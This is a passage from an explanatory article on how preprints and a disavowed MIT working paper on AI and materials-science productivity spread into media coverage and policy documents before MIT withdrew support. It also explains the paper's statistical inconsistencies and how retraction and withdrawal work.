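# How weak and retracted studies of AI and productivity spread through policy debate

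## How a study becomes a fact in policy debate

In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in a former doctoral student's paper on how AI affects materials scientists. Central bankers had already cited the paper, Toner-Rodgers's *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), as evidence.

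Productivity is output per unit of input, most often per hour worked. Over decades it largely determines how fast wages and tax revenue can grow, so a technology that raised it noticeably would change budget forecasts, interest-rate decisions and training policy. Anyone writing a speech or briefing on AI therefore wants a number for its effect on productivity, but few are available. A good share of them come from preprints, which are studies made public before any journal has reviewed and accepted them. Economists usually call these working papers.

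### From preprint to speech

The usual route begins when an author posts the paper on a personal page, on a server such as arXiv, or in a series such as that of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. In its standard notice, which appears on *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), the NBER states that it circulates the paper for discussion and comment, and that neither referees nor its own board have reviewed it.

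Seminars come next, or sometimes first. Colleagues question the method and the interpretation, but they work from slides and a draft and mostly take the data on trust. Meanwhile, a journalist or blogger may pick up the abstract. An official who needs a number for a speech then finds the study's figure and quotes it without the sample size. Later writers can cite the speech without reading the paper.

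Some evidence suggests that citing science helps a policy document get cited by others. In *Quantifying Policy Responses to a Global Emergency* (2020), COVID-19 policy documents that cited at least one scientific paper received more than twice as many citations from other policy documents as those that cited none. This is only a correlation. Well-staffed organizations may both read more science and attract more readers.

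Journal publication is the last stage, and some papers never reach it. *Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2022) found that articles published in five leading economics journals in 2012 and 2013 had taken more than two years on average from submission to acceptance. Three journals in political science and psychology took slightly more than one year, and *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* took about six months. By 2020 the economics average had risen slightly. A typical paper went through three rounds of submission, and nearly a quarter went through a fourth. Authors' revisions also add to the delay, and in the slowest tenth of cases authors held the paper for 26 months while they revised it. These figures exclude time spent at journals that had already rejected the paper, which matters because the top five accept about six percent of submissions.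 Print publication can take longer still, as *Publishing Economics* was accepted by June 2022 and appeared in print in 2024.

Many economics journals now require a documented dataset, but only with the final submission, after the editor has accepted the paper. Outsiders may therefore be unable to rerun the analysis and check for fabricated or mishandled data until years after a policymaker has cited the paper in a speech.

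A large minority of working papers are never published in a journal. Baumann and Wohlrabe (2020), in *Where have all the working papers gone?*, looked at more than 28,000 papers from four major economics series and estimated that 66.5 percent ended up in a journal and about 8 percent as book chapters. They could not find out what happened to the remaining 25.5 percent. An untraced paper is not necessarily wrong, since authors change jobs or fold one paper into another. But someone reading a working paper in its first month cannot know whether it will be published.

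For most readers, the working paper serves as the published version. *Congestion on the Information Superhighway* analyses download and viewing figures for the NBER series, which suggest that working papers have taken over much of the journals' job of spreading results. The same data show that a paper gets less media attention when the NBER releases it in the same week as many others, so which studies reach the press depends partly on timing.

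### Why officials do not wait for the journal

The delay is a bigger problem for studies of AI because the tools keep changing. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents in early 2026 could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A trial that takes two years to be accepted will describe a tool that its users have since replaced. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. They are writing about risks, but a finance ministry faces much the same choice when deciding whether to build an AI productivity gain into its forecast.

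Researchers who write about AI policy also cite preprints more often than they used to. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, counted the scholarly papers on AI and policy that cite at least one arXiv preprint. In the United States, the share rose from 2.78 percent in 2015 to 37.78 percent in 2024. The count covers research papers, not government documents, so it shows what the people who advise officials read, and only indirectly what officials read.

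*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. Preprints made up 41.9 percent of the citations to research articles (1,867 of 4,451). This share did not differ reliably between companies, universities and campaign groups once the analysis allowed for the length of comments and the habits of individual organisations. Of the 921 separate preprints cited, 401 had later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and that share should rise, since many of the rest are recent. Tran and colleagues suggest that commenters cite preprints because computer scientists treat them as normal and because they are free to read, while some journals charge. They also report, as a lead for further work, that 64.1 percent of businesses' citations to their own research went to preprints,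 against 38.5 percent for universities. The comments cover AI regulation in general, so the figures for productivity research alone could differ.

The first months of COVID-19 suggest that an emergency does not always push governments towards unreviewed work. Preprint servers put out far more papers on the disease than journals did, yet *Quantifying Policy Responses to a Global Emergency* records fewer policy citations than average for the servers, and policy documents drew mainly on very recent peer-reviewed articles. The most likely explanation is that medical and scientific journals could keep up, which economics journals cannot. *Who are COVID-19 guidelines & policy documents citing?* (2020), from Overton, a company that indexes policy documents, noted that these documents rarely cite preprints other than economics working papers. Research on AI and productivity therefore deals with a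 fast-moving technology in the discipline whose journals are slowest and whose preprints officials were already used to quoting.

### What a result consists of: an invented trial

Suppose a city office employs 100 clerks who answer letters from residents. The manager picks 50 at random to use an AI drafting tool, and the other 50 work as before. After a month, the clerks with the tool average 24 minutes a letter and the others average 30.

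A manager who draws lots to decide which clerks get the tool is using *random assignment*. If the manager had asked for volunteers, the fastest typists might have come forward, and they would have outperformed their colleagues with or without the tool. Drawing lots spreads fast and slow clerks across both groups, along with any differences nobody thought to measure, so a gap between the groups must come from either the tool or chance.

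The *treatment effect* is the change that the tool causes. The trial's estimate is 30 − 24 = 6 minutes a letter. Strictly, this is the effect of access, because some of the fifty may never have opened the tool. If only 30 did, and the offer made no difference to the other 20, the average saving among users was 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 minutes a letter. Both numbers are correct, but a careless writer can report one as the other.

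Chance still has to be dealt with, since another draw of lots would have given a slightly different gap. The *standard error* measures how far the estimate would vary in this way. Say that clerks' average times have a standard deviation, a measure of their usual spread around the group's mean, of 10 minutes in each group. The standard error of the difference is then

√(10²/50 + 10²/50) = 2 minutes.

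Going about two standard errors either side of the estimate gives an interval of 2 to 10 minutes. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in roughly 95 of every 100 trials like this one. So the tool probably helps, but the office does not know whether it helps a little or a lot.

The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the tool made no difference. A gap of three standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.003. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the tool is useless, and it doesn't show whether the clerks were typical or the records were honestly kept. With five clerks in each group instead of fifty, the standard error would be 6.3 minutes, and the same 6-minute gap would have a p-value of about 0.37.

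Each clerk writes five letters in an eight-hour day, so the tool saves 30 minutes a day. Suppose the clerks then spend ten minutes a day correcting the drafts, which the timing of individual letters had missed. The net saving is 20 minutes, about 4 percent of the working day. If the clerks spend that time on other useful work, output per hour rises by about 4 percent. If every letter has to wait for one overworked supervisor to sign it, the office sends no more letters than before, and productivity doesn't change unless the office cuts paid hours. Productivity would fall if the letters got worse and residents came back with complaints.

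The trial therefore supports claims of 20 percent less time per letter, 25 percent more letters per hour of drafting, and at most 4 percent more output per working day. A press officer can truthfully report any of them. None of the three is strong evidence about lawyers or next year's tool. A result's *external validity* is how far it holds for other people, tasks, tools and dates, and random assignment does not ensure it.

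### Fabricated, weak and misreported studies

In a fabricated study, nobody ran the trial, or somebody altered the records afterwards. The reported statistics may not reveal this, because a forger can choose the standard error as well as the effect. Exposing the fabrication usually takes evidence from outside the paper, such as the raw files, the contract with the employer, or a specialist's knowledge that the work could not have gone as described. A fabricated estimate has no evidential value, so readers should disregard it entirely instead of assuming a smaller effect.

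A study can be honest but weak. A manager might put only five clerks in each group, let them volunteer, or ask them to guess how much time they had saved. Or twenty offices might test a tool that does nothing, and only the one that gets a p-value below 0.05 by luck issues a press release. This is *publication bias*, and it can mislead readers even when every researcher has behaved well. Weak studies still provide some information, but they call for wider margins of error and better trials. It would be unfair to accuse the researchers of wrongdoing.

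Sometimes a study is sound but others misreport it. In one case, a sound trial's author wrote "20 percent less time per letter", and a minister then said in a speech that AI made public servants 25 percent more productive. The speech needs correcting rather than the paper, and journals have no power to correct speeches.

Publishers' rules address the first two problems but cannot address the third. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from NISO, an American standards body for publishing and libraries, attributes unreliable content to honest error, naive mistakes or research misconduct, which it defines as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. MIT used the word "misconduct" about the materials-science paper but, citing student privacy law, did not disclose the outcome of its review, so its statement does not show which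 form the misconduct took.

### Retraction, withdrawal and disavowal

A *retraction* is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published. NISO treats the notice as a separate publication with its own metadata, so that databases can attach the warning to the article. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, sets the usual thresholds. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, a small error that leaves the conclusions standing calls for a correction, while clear evidence of unreliable findings or of misconduct calls for retraction. An *expression of concern* is for cases where the doubts are serious and credible but the evidence is inconclusive or an institution is still investigating. The current guidance also covers reviews and meta-analyses whose conclusions rest on retracted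 work. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that a rise in retractions and complaints about their timeliness had helped prompt the revision (*New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*).

A paper can stay online after it is withdrawn from a preprint server. According to arXiv's help page, *Withdrawing an article*, nobody can completely delete a paper once the server has announced it. A withdrawal adds a new version that gives the reason and has no link to the text. The earlier versions stay online in full, under a banner that points to the withdrawal, but someone who saved the PDF before the withdrawal won't see the banner in their copy.

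A *disavowal* is a public statement by an institution or sponsor that it no longer stands behind a study. It has no standard format. MIT issued one partly because it lacked the power to do more. MIT believed that only an author could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, and the author had not done so despite MIT's instruction. MIT therefore wrote to arXiv itself, and arXiv's administrators marked the paper as withdrawn four days after the public statement.

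The materials-science paper was not, strictly speaking, retracted, though many people have since described it that way. The author had submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but no journal published it, so none could retract it. MIT disavowed it and arXiv withdrew it, but neither process includes sending a correction to people who had already quoted its numbers.

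## The materials-science paper and how it was found out

The disavowed paper began to circulate in November 2024, when its author was a doctoral student in economics still taking his core classes. In it he described an experiment at a large, unnamed American company, which had supposedly given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its research laboratory and randomly chosen which teams got it first. A real experiment of that kind would have been unusually good evidence on whether AI speeds up invention, since the best-known earlier studies had covered writers, programmers and customer-service staff.

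The numbers below matter only because people quoted them, and because several of them contradict one another.

### The experiment as described

According to Toner-Rodgers, the laboratory's tool did what materials scientists call inverse design. A scientist entered the properties a new material should have, and a neural network proposed chemical structures likely to have them. Many proposals would turn out to be unstable or otherwise useless, so people still had to pick the promising ones, make them and test them.

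The company randomly assigned 221 teams to get the tool in three waves about six months apart, starting in May 2022. The waves included 404, 419 and 195 scientists. In a staggered rollout like this, the teams still waiting for the tool show what would have happened without it. He used a regression to compare each team's monthly output with that team's average and with the output of all the teams that month, and attributed the remaining difference to the tool. A material counted as discovered once it entered the laboratory's database of compounds fit for use in products.

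According to the paper, scientists using the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and built 17 percent more product prototypes. The starting point was low, at an average of roughly one new material per scientist every two years. Discoveries and patents rose five or six months after the tool arrived and prototypes rose after more than a year, the order one would expect.

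Economists were most interested in who gained. Toner-Rodgers reported that the top tenth of scientists, ranked by their earlier output, raised their output by 81 percent, while the bottom third gained very little. He attributed the difference to judgement. He wrote that the tool automated 57 percent of the work of thinking up candidate materials, so scientists spent more of their time choosing among its suggestions, and those with the weakest judgement ranked the suggestions no better than chance. He contrasted this with recent studies of language models, which had not found that AI widened the gap between strong and weak workers.

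He also reported a survey of the laboratory, to which 447 scientists replied. According to him, 82 percent of them were less satisfied with their work than before, and the most common complaint was that the work no longer used their skills.

The design has a weakness that would matter even if the data were real. With waves six months apart, every team had the tool by about May 2023. The headline percentages come from the last five months of a sample that ended in June 2024, when there were no teams without the tool to compare against. A regression will still produce an estimate, but it has to rely on earlier months and on differences in how long each team had had the tool, which is a weaker comparison than the abstract suggests.

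### Why people believed it

Two MIT economists publicly vouched for the work: Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, and David Autor, a leading labour economist. The Wall Street Journal photographed the student standing between them. Acemoglu called the paper "fantastic" and Autor said he was "floored", as Ben Shindel, a blogger with a background in materials science, later recalled in The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025).

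The paper also looked legitimate. On the first page, its author thanked both professors, acknowledged a grant and gave an ethics approval number. He had presented the paper at an NBER seminar. He reported on his website that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the top journal in the field, had invited him to revise and resubmit it, which editors usually do only when they think they may publish a paper.

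None of these signs required anyone to check where the data came from. An ethics board considers how a study will treat its participants, a funder backs a researcher or a plan, and a seminar audience sees slides. Acemoglu and Autor knew a great deal about labour markets, but they could not have used that knowledge to tell whether a laboratory of this size existed.

The paper's findings went against the views of both professors, as Dugan and Lahart point out in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (2025), a reconstruction for the Wall Street Journal. Autor had argued that AI might narrow the gap between experts and everyone else, and Acemoglu doubted that it would do much for productivity. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that they liked the paper because it agreed with them, and a result that suits neither side can look more honest.

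The student's account of how he got the data was also plausible. He said an old classmate worked at the company and had told him about the experiment. Economists do get private records through contacts like this, often on condition that they not name the firm, which also prevents readers from checking with it.

### What a materials scientist noticed

Shindel published his criticisms on the day of MIT's statement and admitted that he had the benefit of hindsight. He had seen the press coverage months earlier, but the result sounded reasonable, so he did not open the paper.

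Shindel first objected that the company was implausible. Very few American firms could have more than a thousand scientists working on materials discovery alone, and this one also spread them fairly evenly over very different fields: 32 percent on metals and alloys, 25 percent on biomaterials, 24 percent on polymers and 19 percent on ceramics and glasses. He considered 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning, but none fit well. He also found the laboratory too uniform, with hundreds of teams of similar size doing similar tasks and tracking the same measures. He thought an economics student might picture industrial research this way.

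He also asked why a company would run a randomised trial on its own staff and then give the results to a first-year student instead of publishing them. This point is weaker than those about the size and the mix of specialities, because companies do share data with academics on condition of anonymity, and some don't want competitors to know which tools work.

The reported results were all clear and all pointed the same way. Materials, patents and prototypes increased, as did quality and novelty. The scientists' own accounts of how they spent their time matched the laboratory's logs. Even a round of layoffs fitted the pattern. In the last month of the sample, which the main analysis left out, the company dismissed 3 percent of its researchers, disproportionately from the quarter of researchers with the weakest judgement.

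Real experiments rarely go this well. If ten effects all exist and each of ten independent tests has an 80 percent chance of detecting its effect, all ten tests will succeed only about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The outcomes in one laboratory would be related, so the true odds would be better, and honest authors sometimes leave out tests that failed. A clean set of results is therefore little more than a reason to check the paper more closely.

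Shindel's strongest criticisms concern the materials science. To show that AI led to more novel materials, Toner-Rodgers claimed to have compared the atomic structure of each new crystal with more than 150,000 known ones. In The BS Detector, Shindel doubted that an economics student could have done such a demanding calculation, and objected that a single similarity score makes little sense across classes of material. A new alloy will resemble known alloys to a different degree than a new polymer resembles known polymers, and the paper had no method for putting them on the same scale. The distribution of scores also looked strikingly like a chart of drug molecules in another paper the student had cited.

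The last step of the formula passes a ratio through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to get a similarity score between 0 and 1. The ratio cannot be negative, and the standard sigmoid turns any number from zero upwards into a score of at least 0.5. Yet Toner-Rodgers reported that most of the new crystals clustered around 0.45, with a smaller group near 0. The standard sigmoid could not have produced those scores, though he may have used a different function from the one he printed. He also wrote in the text that the tool makes new materials less similar to known ones, but the change in similarity appears in the table as a positive number.

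His measure of quality is no better. For each material, he measured how far each targeted property was from the scientists' goal and combined the gaps into one index. The BS Detector objected that laboratories seldom have single-value targets, that some properties vary so widely that they would dominate the index, and that companies care at least as much about durability, cost and ease of manufacture.

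This printed formula doesn't work either. To put different properties on a common scale, it divides each squared gap by the property's standard deviation, when it should divide by the standard deviation squared. As a result, a property recorded in thousandths of a unit would weigh a thousand times as much as the same property recorded in whole units. Where scientists wanted as much of something as possible, he set the target at infinity, which makes the gap infinite and the material's calculated quality zero, however good the material is.

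Referees often find notation errors in honest papers, and any one of these could be such an error. But it is odd that an index with these defects showed a statistically significant improvement in all six versions he reported.

### Arithmetic that anyone could check

Readers could find other problems without knowing anything about materials, using only the paper's tables and a calculator. Economists mark their estimates with stars: one for a p-value below 0.10, two for below 0.05 and three for below 0.01. To check the stars, a reader divides the estimate by its standard error. The ratio should be at least about 1.64 for one star, 1.96 for two and 2.58 for three.

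In the simplest version of the main result, the estimate for new materials is 0.195 and the standard error is 0.105:

0.195 ÷ 0.105 = 1.86

That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, enough for one star. The table gives it three. For prototypes, the simplest estimate is 0.024 with a standard error of 0.015:

0.024 ÷ 0.015 = 1.6

The p-value is about 0.11, which earns no star at all, and the table gives it two. These are not the only cases in the paper by Toner-Rodgers:

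| Result | Estimate | Standard error | Ratio | Level printed | Level the ratio supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New materials, no controls | 0.195 | 0.105 | 1.86 | 1% | 10% |
| New materials, team and month controls | 0.212 | 0.092 | 2.30 | 1% | 5% |
| Prototypes, no controls | 0.024 | 0.015 | 1.60 | 5% | none |
| Large-scale properties, share in top tenth | 0.0014 | 0.008 | 0.18 | 5% | none |
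| Patent filings, Poisson regression | 0.31 | 0.022 | 14.1 | 5% | 1% |

The fourth row may contain a misprint for 0.014, but even that would justify only one star. The last row instead understates the strength of the result. Statistical software normally adds the stars automatically, so mistakes in both directions suggest that someone typed them in by hand.

Two of the appendix tables list the same standard errors for materials, patents and prototypes (0.092, 0.022 and 0.010), although their estimates differ. One table reports permutation tests, which reshuffle the assignment of teams to see what chance alone would produce. The other reports a Poisson regression, a method for counts that measures effects on a logarithmic scale. Two such different methods would be very unlikely to produce the same three standard errors to three decimal places.

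Toner-Rodgers also wrote that the Poisson regression and a similar model, the negative binomial, gave nearly identical estimates. But for new materials, the Poisson coefficient is 0.34, usually interpreted as an increase of about 40 percent, while the negative binomial coefficient is 0.098, or about 10 percent.

The paper's figures on the scientists are also inconsistent. In the main table, the 1,018 scientists had been at the firm for an average of 7.1 years. In the survey appendix, the average was 8.3 years for the 447 who replied and 10.6 years for the 571 who did not, which works out to 9.6 years for the whole group. The survey came at the end of the study, when the scientists had been at the firm longer, and this could explain some of the difference. But they would also have been older by then, and their average age is lower in the appendix (44.7 for the two groups combined) than in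 the main table (45.8).

Honest working papers often have wrong significance stars, and an author can paste a column into the wrong table by mistake, so arithmetic like this cannot establish whether errors came from carelessness or fabrication. But it can show that the tables did not all come from one set of records in the way the paper describes. A reader who had found that in December 2024 would have had good reason to ask to see the data.

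### From an email to a public statement

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, did ask questions about the paper. According to Dugan and Lahart, he thought the technology sounded too good for when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with enough scientists, 3M and Corning, and he could not see why either would keep quiet about such a success. On 5 January 2025, a week after the student had appeared in the Wall Street Journal, Elkan emailed Acemoglu and Autor to question the paper's "academic integrity", and the two professors began to investigate.

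On 31 January Corning, which makes specialty glass and other materials, filed a complaint with the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency that handles domain-name disputes. Somebody had registered corningresearch.com, which could be used to send emails that appeared to come from the company. The agency identified the student as the apparent registrant in its written decision. He never responded to the complaint, and Corning won the transfer of the domain.

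Shindel guessed that the site was used to produce emails or documents that would convince an adviser. The complaint doesn't establish that, but it suggests that someone had imitated one of the few companies that fitted the paper's description.

In February Acemoglu and Autor took the matter to MIT's Committee on Discipline, which reviewed it confidentially. The student kept promoting the paper and presented it on 5 March at an online workshop of the Materials Research Society. MIT published its statement on 16 May, a little over four months after Elkan's email. MIT also notified the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

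During those months the paper carried no warning. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two official documents that referred to it, from the Congressional Research Service and the European Central Bank, dated 27 March and 1 April 2025. A public warning in February might have prevented both references, but it might also have ruined the student even if the committee had later cleared them. MIT had nothing like a journal's expression of concern to attach to an unpublished paper.

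arXiv's withdrawal of 20 May 2025 left the version of 24 December 2024 readable, with every table discussed above. That was not the first version in circulation. MIT dated the arXiv posting to November, but arXiv's own record gives December, and Stanford University lists a version of 26 November.

### What MIT said, and what others have concluded

MIT worded its criticism carefully, and later accounts have often gone further than it did. In its letter to arXiv, MIT wrote that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the veracity of the research. Acemoglu and Autor repeated this in their own statement and added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. They said they had gone public because the paper was already affecting projections of what AI would do for science.

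MIT kept the review's outcome confidential and did not describe the evidence or say whether the company, the tool or the experiment had ever existed. It did not name the author, but noted that he was no longer at MIT.

The conclusion that the student made everything up comes from outsiders. The BS Detector called the paper entirely fraudulent, but Shindel thought it only likely that the data were invented and conceded that he would be embarrassed if a real laboratory had supplied them. Dugan and Lahart wrote that the student appeared to have invented the entire study. Corning and 3M told the two reporters that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him. The reporters also obtained a draft from April 2024. Between that draft and one from September, the number of teams fell from 421 to 221, and the AI tool's share of idea generation fell from more than three-quarters to 57 percent.

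The student gave other students a different account in a WhatsApp message in May 2025, Dugan and Lahart report. He maintained that the data were real, but said that the company had wanted to pull out and that he had faked a data-use agreement instead of abandoning the paper. He called this "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty". He did not reply to the reporters.

The public evidence doesn't rule out his account. Two companies have denied involvement, though Shindel had thought of others. A researcher may also redefine a team between drafts. But a forged agreement would explain only a missing permission, not the two incompatible figures for how long the same people had worked at the firm, or why MIT doubted the research itself as well as the origin of the data. Wholesale invention is the most likely explanation, but it is still an inference. Writing that MIT found the data to be fabricated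 attributes to MIT a finding it has not published.

### Would peer review have caught it?

If everyone had waited for referees to read the paper before citing it, it would certainly have stayed out of speeches in early 2025. It is much less clear whether referees would have rejected it.

Shindel, writing in The BS Detector, expected that without all the publicity the paper would have passed review and embarrassed the journal later. The most obviously false parts were about materials, and an economics journal would probably have sent the paper to economists. The author's website listed a request from the editors for a revision, which would mean referees had already read the paper. But the author is the only source for that request, and not a reliable one.

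The errors in the tables would not necessarily have led to the paper's rejection either. A referee who divided 0.195 by 0.105 would have asked the author to correct the significance stars, which he could have done in an afternoon. The published version would then have looked more reliable than the preprint. Referees assume that the study took place, so their advice also helps an author who is inventing results.

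Peer review has a better chance of catching fabricated data when a journal asks for the data itself. Faking the records of 1,018 people is harder than faking a page of averages, because every table has to follow from the same records. But journals usually ask for data only after accepting a paper, and authors who use a company's confidential records can often get an exemption.

A referee from materials science might have done more. Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist, expressed doubts when the paper came out, mainly because novelty is hard to define for materials. The BS Detector suggested that arXiv allow comments, so that economists could see a specialist's warning beside the paper. In the end, a computer scientist with no formal role wrote to the author's mentors, and his doubts were mostly about the company rather than the statistics. Dugan and Lahart report that MIT's economists have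 since discussed examining the raw data behind graduate students' papers.

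## Where the materials-science result was repeated, and who corrected it

The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of Toner-Rodgers's paper in November 2024, the month the paper appeared. By the end of April 2025, the result had also appeared in a national newspaper, an NPR newsletter, two podcasts, a science magazine and three official texts. Every account relied on the same paper or on its author, so together they amounted to only one piece of evidence.

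Most of these texts appeared after Elkan's email of 5 January, but MIT had not yet given a warning, so it would be unfair to blame the writers for missing the problem. The writers differ a good deal in how much they relied on the study and in what they did about it afterwards.

### Newspapers, podcasts and blogs

On 29 December 2024, the Wall Street Journal published "Will AI Help or Hurt Workers?", an article based on the paper. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who writes a blog on technology and innovation, said the article caught his attention partly because its photograph showed the student with two economists whose research he had followed for years. In February he summarised the paper at length. It reminded him of a 2017 seminar at MIT, where the economist Avi Goldfarb discussed how the value of human judgement changes as machines make prediction cheaper. Goldfarb and his colleagues expected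 judgement to become more valuable, and the paper fitted that theory because it described a laboratory where the scientists with the best judgement pulled ahead. Wladawsky-Berger wrote that the results "confirm" that AI-assisted discoveries lead to new product lines, which a single unreviewed study could not do even if it were honest.

Low (2025), another blogger, reposted text from the Journal article in January, within about a month of its publication, and credited its reporter, Justin Lahart. Low also turned the result into advice for employers, adding that they might need to invest more in training their workers to get the best return on AI.

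NPR's Planet Money newsletter *What America's top economists are saying about AI and inequality* (7 January 2025) used the paper to discuss whether AI would narrow or widen the gap between high and low earners. Its author, Greg Rosalsky, was reporting from the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. Several early studies had found that weaker workers gained most. Rosalsky contrasted these with an experiment in Kenya, in which five economists gave entrepreneurs access to a business adviser built on the language model GPT-4. The strongest performers did just over 20 percent better with the adviser, and the weakest did roughly 10 percent worse.

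Rosalsky then wrote that Toner-Rodgers had "found something similar", and suggested that in many fields AI could help top performers pull further ahead, but he called the evidence mixed. Without the materials-science paper, the Kenyan experiment would have supported his point only for entrepreneurs taking advice from a chatbot. The apparent agreement between results from Kenyan businesses and an American laboratory made it easier to believe that the pattern was general. He also described Toner-Rodgers, a second-year student, as an "MIT economist", which made him sound more senior than he was.

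A week later, on 14 January, The Atlantic's podcast Good on Paper released *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), an interview with the student about his research. The interview depends almost entirely on the study.

The paper played a much smaller part in Freakonomics Radio's *Is San Francisco a Failed State?*, an early 2025 episode whose guests included the city's former mayor. The episode briefly described it as a study by an MIT graduate student in which researchers with AI discovered 44 percent more materials than a randomly chosen group without it. According to Futurism, *Nature* also covered the findings, so they reached working scientists as well as people interested in the economy.

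The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours used the paper in an argument about how soon AI might match people at most intellectual work. The original version of *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published in March 2025, said that an AI tool had made top materials scientists 80 percent faster at finding new materials. The author expected many more results like this. The figure was the gain reported for the top tenth of scientists, and the passage did not mention that the average gain was about half as large or that the bottom third had gained very little. The study was one example of what AI might do for science, and removing it would change the article's forecast little, because the forecast rested mainly on trends in computing power and test scores.

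Quanta Magazine relied on the paper more heavily than any other magazine and was one of the last to use it. Its article *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) appeared on 30 April, just over two weeks before MIT's statement. One section, "Misery and Efficiency", opens with the laboratory, its productivity gains and its unhappy scientists, and quotes one who felt that much of their education was now worthless. Quanta also asked scientists for their views on the findings. Philip Romero, a protein engineer at Duke University, was reminded of old arguments about AI in his own field, where he thought satisfaction had gone up. Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested that autonomy might explain the difference, because the industrial scientists were carrying out a machine's ideas instead of their own.

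Her suggestion is reasonable and may be true of some laboratories, but the pattern she was explaining probably never occurred. A fabricated result can waste experts' time even when nobody repeats its numbers, and their explanations can make it sound more plausible.

The result also changed slightly as people retold it. Toner-Rodgers had reported more patents filed and more prototypes built, but Quanta Magazine described these as patents obtained and products created. A filing is only an application, and many prototypes never go on sale. The phrase "downstream product innovation" in the paper's abstract made this mistake easier to make. Both Quanta Magazine and Freakonomics Radio presented the 44 percent as a comparison with scientists who did not have the tool. In fact, every team had it during the months that figure is based on, though the abstract does not mention this.

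### A footnote in a Federal Reserve speech

On 18 February 2025 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke about AI at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Barr (2025) described two hypothetical futures and said that neither was a prediction. In one, AI helps people do their existing work more efficiently. In the other, AI makes discoveries that transform the economy, and Barr imagined programmable materials and self-healing substances that would reshape construction and consumer goods. He cites four sources for the sentence about these materials in footnote 24, including the materials-science paper.

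The footnote begins "For more on material sciences innovation, see", which is how writers usually introduce further reading. The other sources are a magazine article on a laboratory assistant powered by GPT-4, a review of research on programmable mechanical metamaterials, and a paper on simulating evolution with a language model. The review is closer to what Barr was describing than the student's paper, which studied how many compounds a company's scientists had found. Barr gave no figures from that paper, called the whole scenario speculative, and could have deleted the reference without changing the speech.

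In his more cautious scenario, Barr said that AI-driven experiments would speed up the discovery of new materials. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have measured this effect, so his paper would have fitted best here, but Barr cited a Forbes article about electronics instead.

Barr also did not use the paper when he discussed which workers gain from AI. He said that experiments suggested AI could bring weaker workers closer to the level of stronger ones, and that in other cases it might help the highest performers and leave them more time for creative or strategic work. The student had reported almost the opposite about creative work, since the tool supposedly took over much of the thinking that the scientists he described enjoyed. Whoever compiled the footnotes seems to have treated the paper as background on AI and materials rather than as a measurement.

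The error is minor, but it could still mislead, because a reader might assume that Federal Reserve staff had checked a paper before listing it, just as earlier readers had trusted the two professors in the photograph.

### One of three cases in a briefing for Congress

The Congressional Research Service, which prepares non-partisan analysis for the US Congress, issued the first version of *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* on 27 March 2025. Elizabeth Weber Handwerker, an analyst in labour policy, wrote the three-page briefing.

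Handwerker explained that few studies had yet documented how generative AI was changing people's experience of work, and summarised three, which covered software developers, customer-support agents and the materials scientists. All three described staggered rollouts. Choosing studies by their design is sensible, but it does not screen out a paper whose design was made up.

The materials-science paper made up a third of the briefing's evidence, but in some ways it counted for more because it supplied the only percentage for how much a tool had raised workers' output. A congressional aide looking for a number to quote would have found that figure, 44 percent. Handwerker wrote that developers and support agents had also done better with AI, but she didn't give the size of the developers' gain, and she expressed the support agents' gain as months of experience.

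The briefing's main conclusion also depended on the paper's disagreement with two other studies. Less experienced developers and support agents had gained most from AI, but among scientists the most productive had gained most. Handwerker thought differences between the tools were the likely reason. She wrote that the conflicting findings "highlight how much is still unknown about which workers will be most affected". Her caution would have been sensible if all three studies had been sound, but the conflict she explained to Congress had probably never existed.

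The briefing also misrepresented the paper in one respect. Handwerker wrote that the less productive scientists reported lower job satisfaction. But in a passage Wladawsky-Berger quoted, the student claimed that satisfaction had fallen fairly uniformly, even among the scientists who gained most from AI. Someone who read only the briefing could conclude that it had fallen only among those the tool failed to help, a different problem that a committee considering AI's effects on working conditions would need to address differently.

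Handwerker did not mention that the author was a student or that no journal had published the paper. She also did not give the publication status of the other two studies, so readers could not tell from the briefing which of the three had received the most scrutiny.

### Lagarde's prediction about inequality

Five days later, on 1 April, Christine Lagarde opened a conference on AI in Frankfurt. Her speech, *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde 2025), discussed productivity first, using growth estimates from other economists. She turned to the materials-science paper only when she asked how the gains would be shared among workers.

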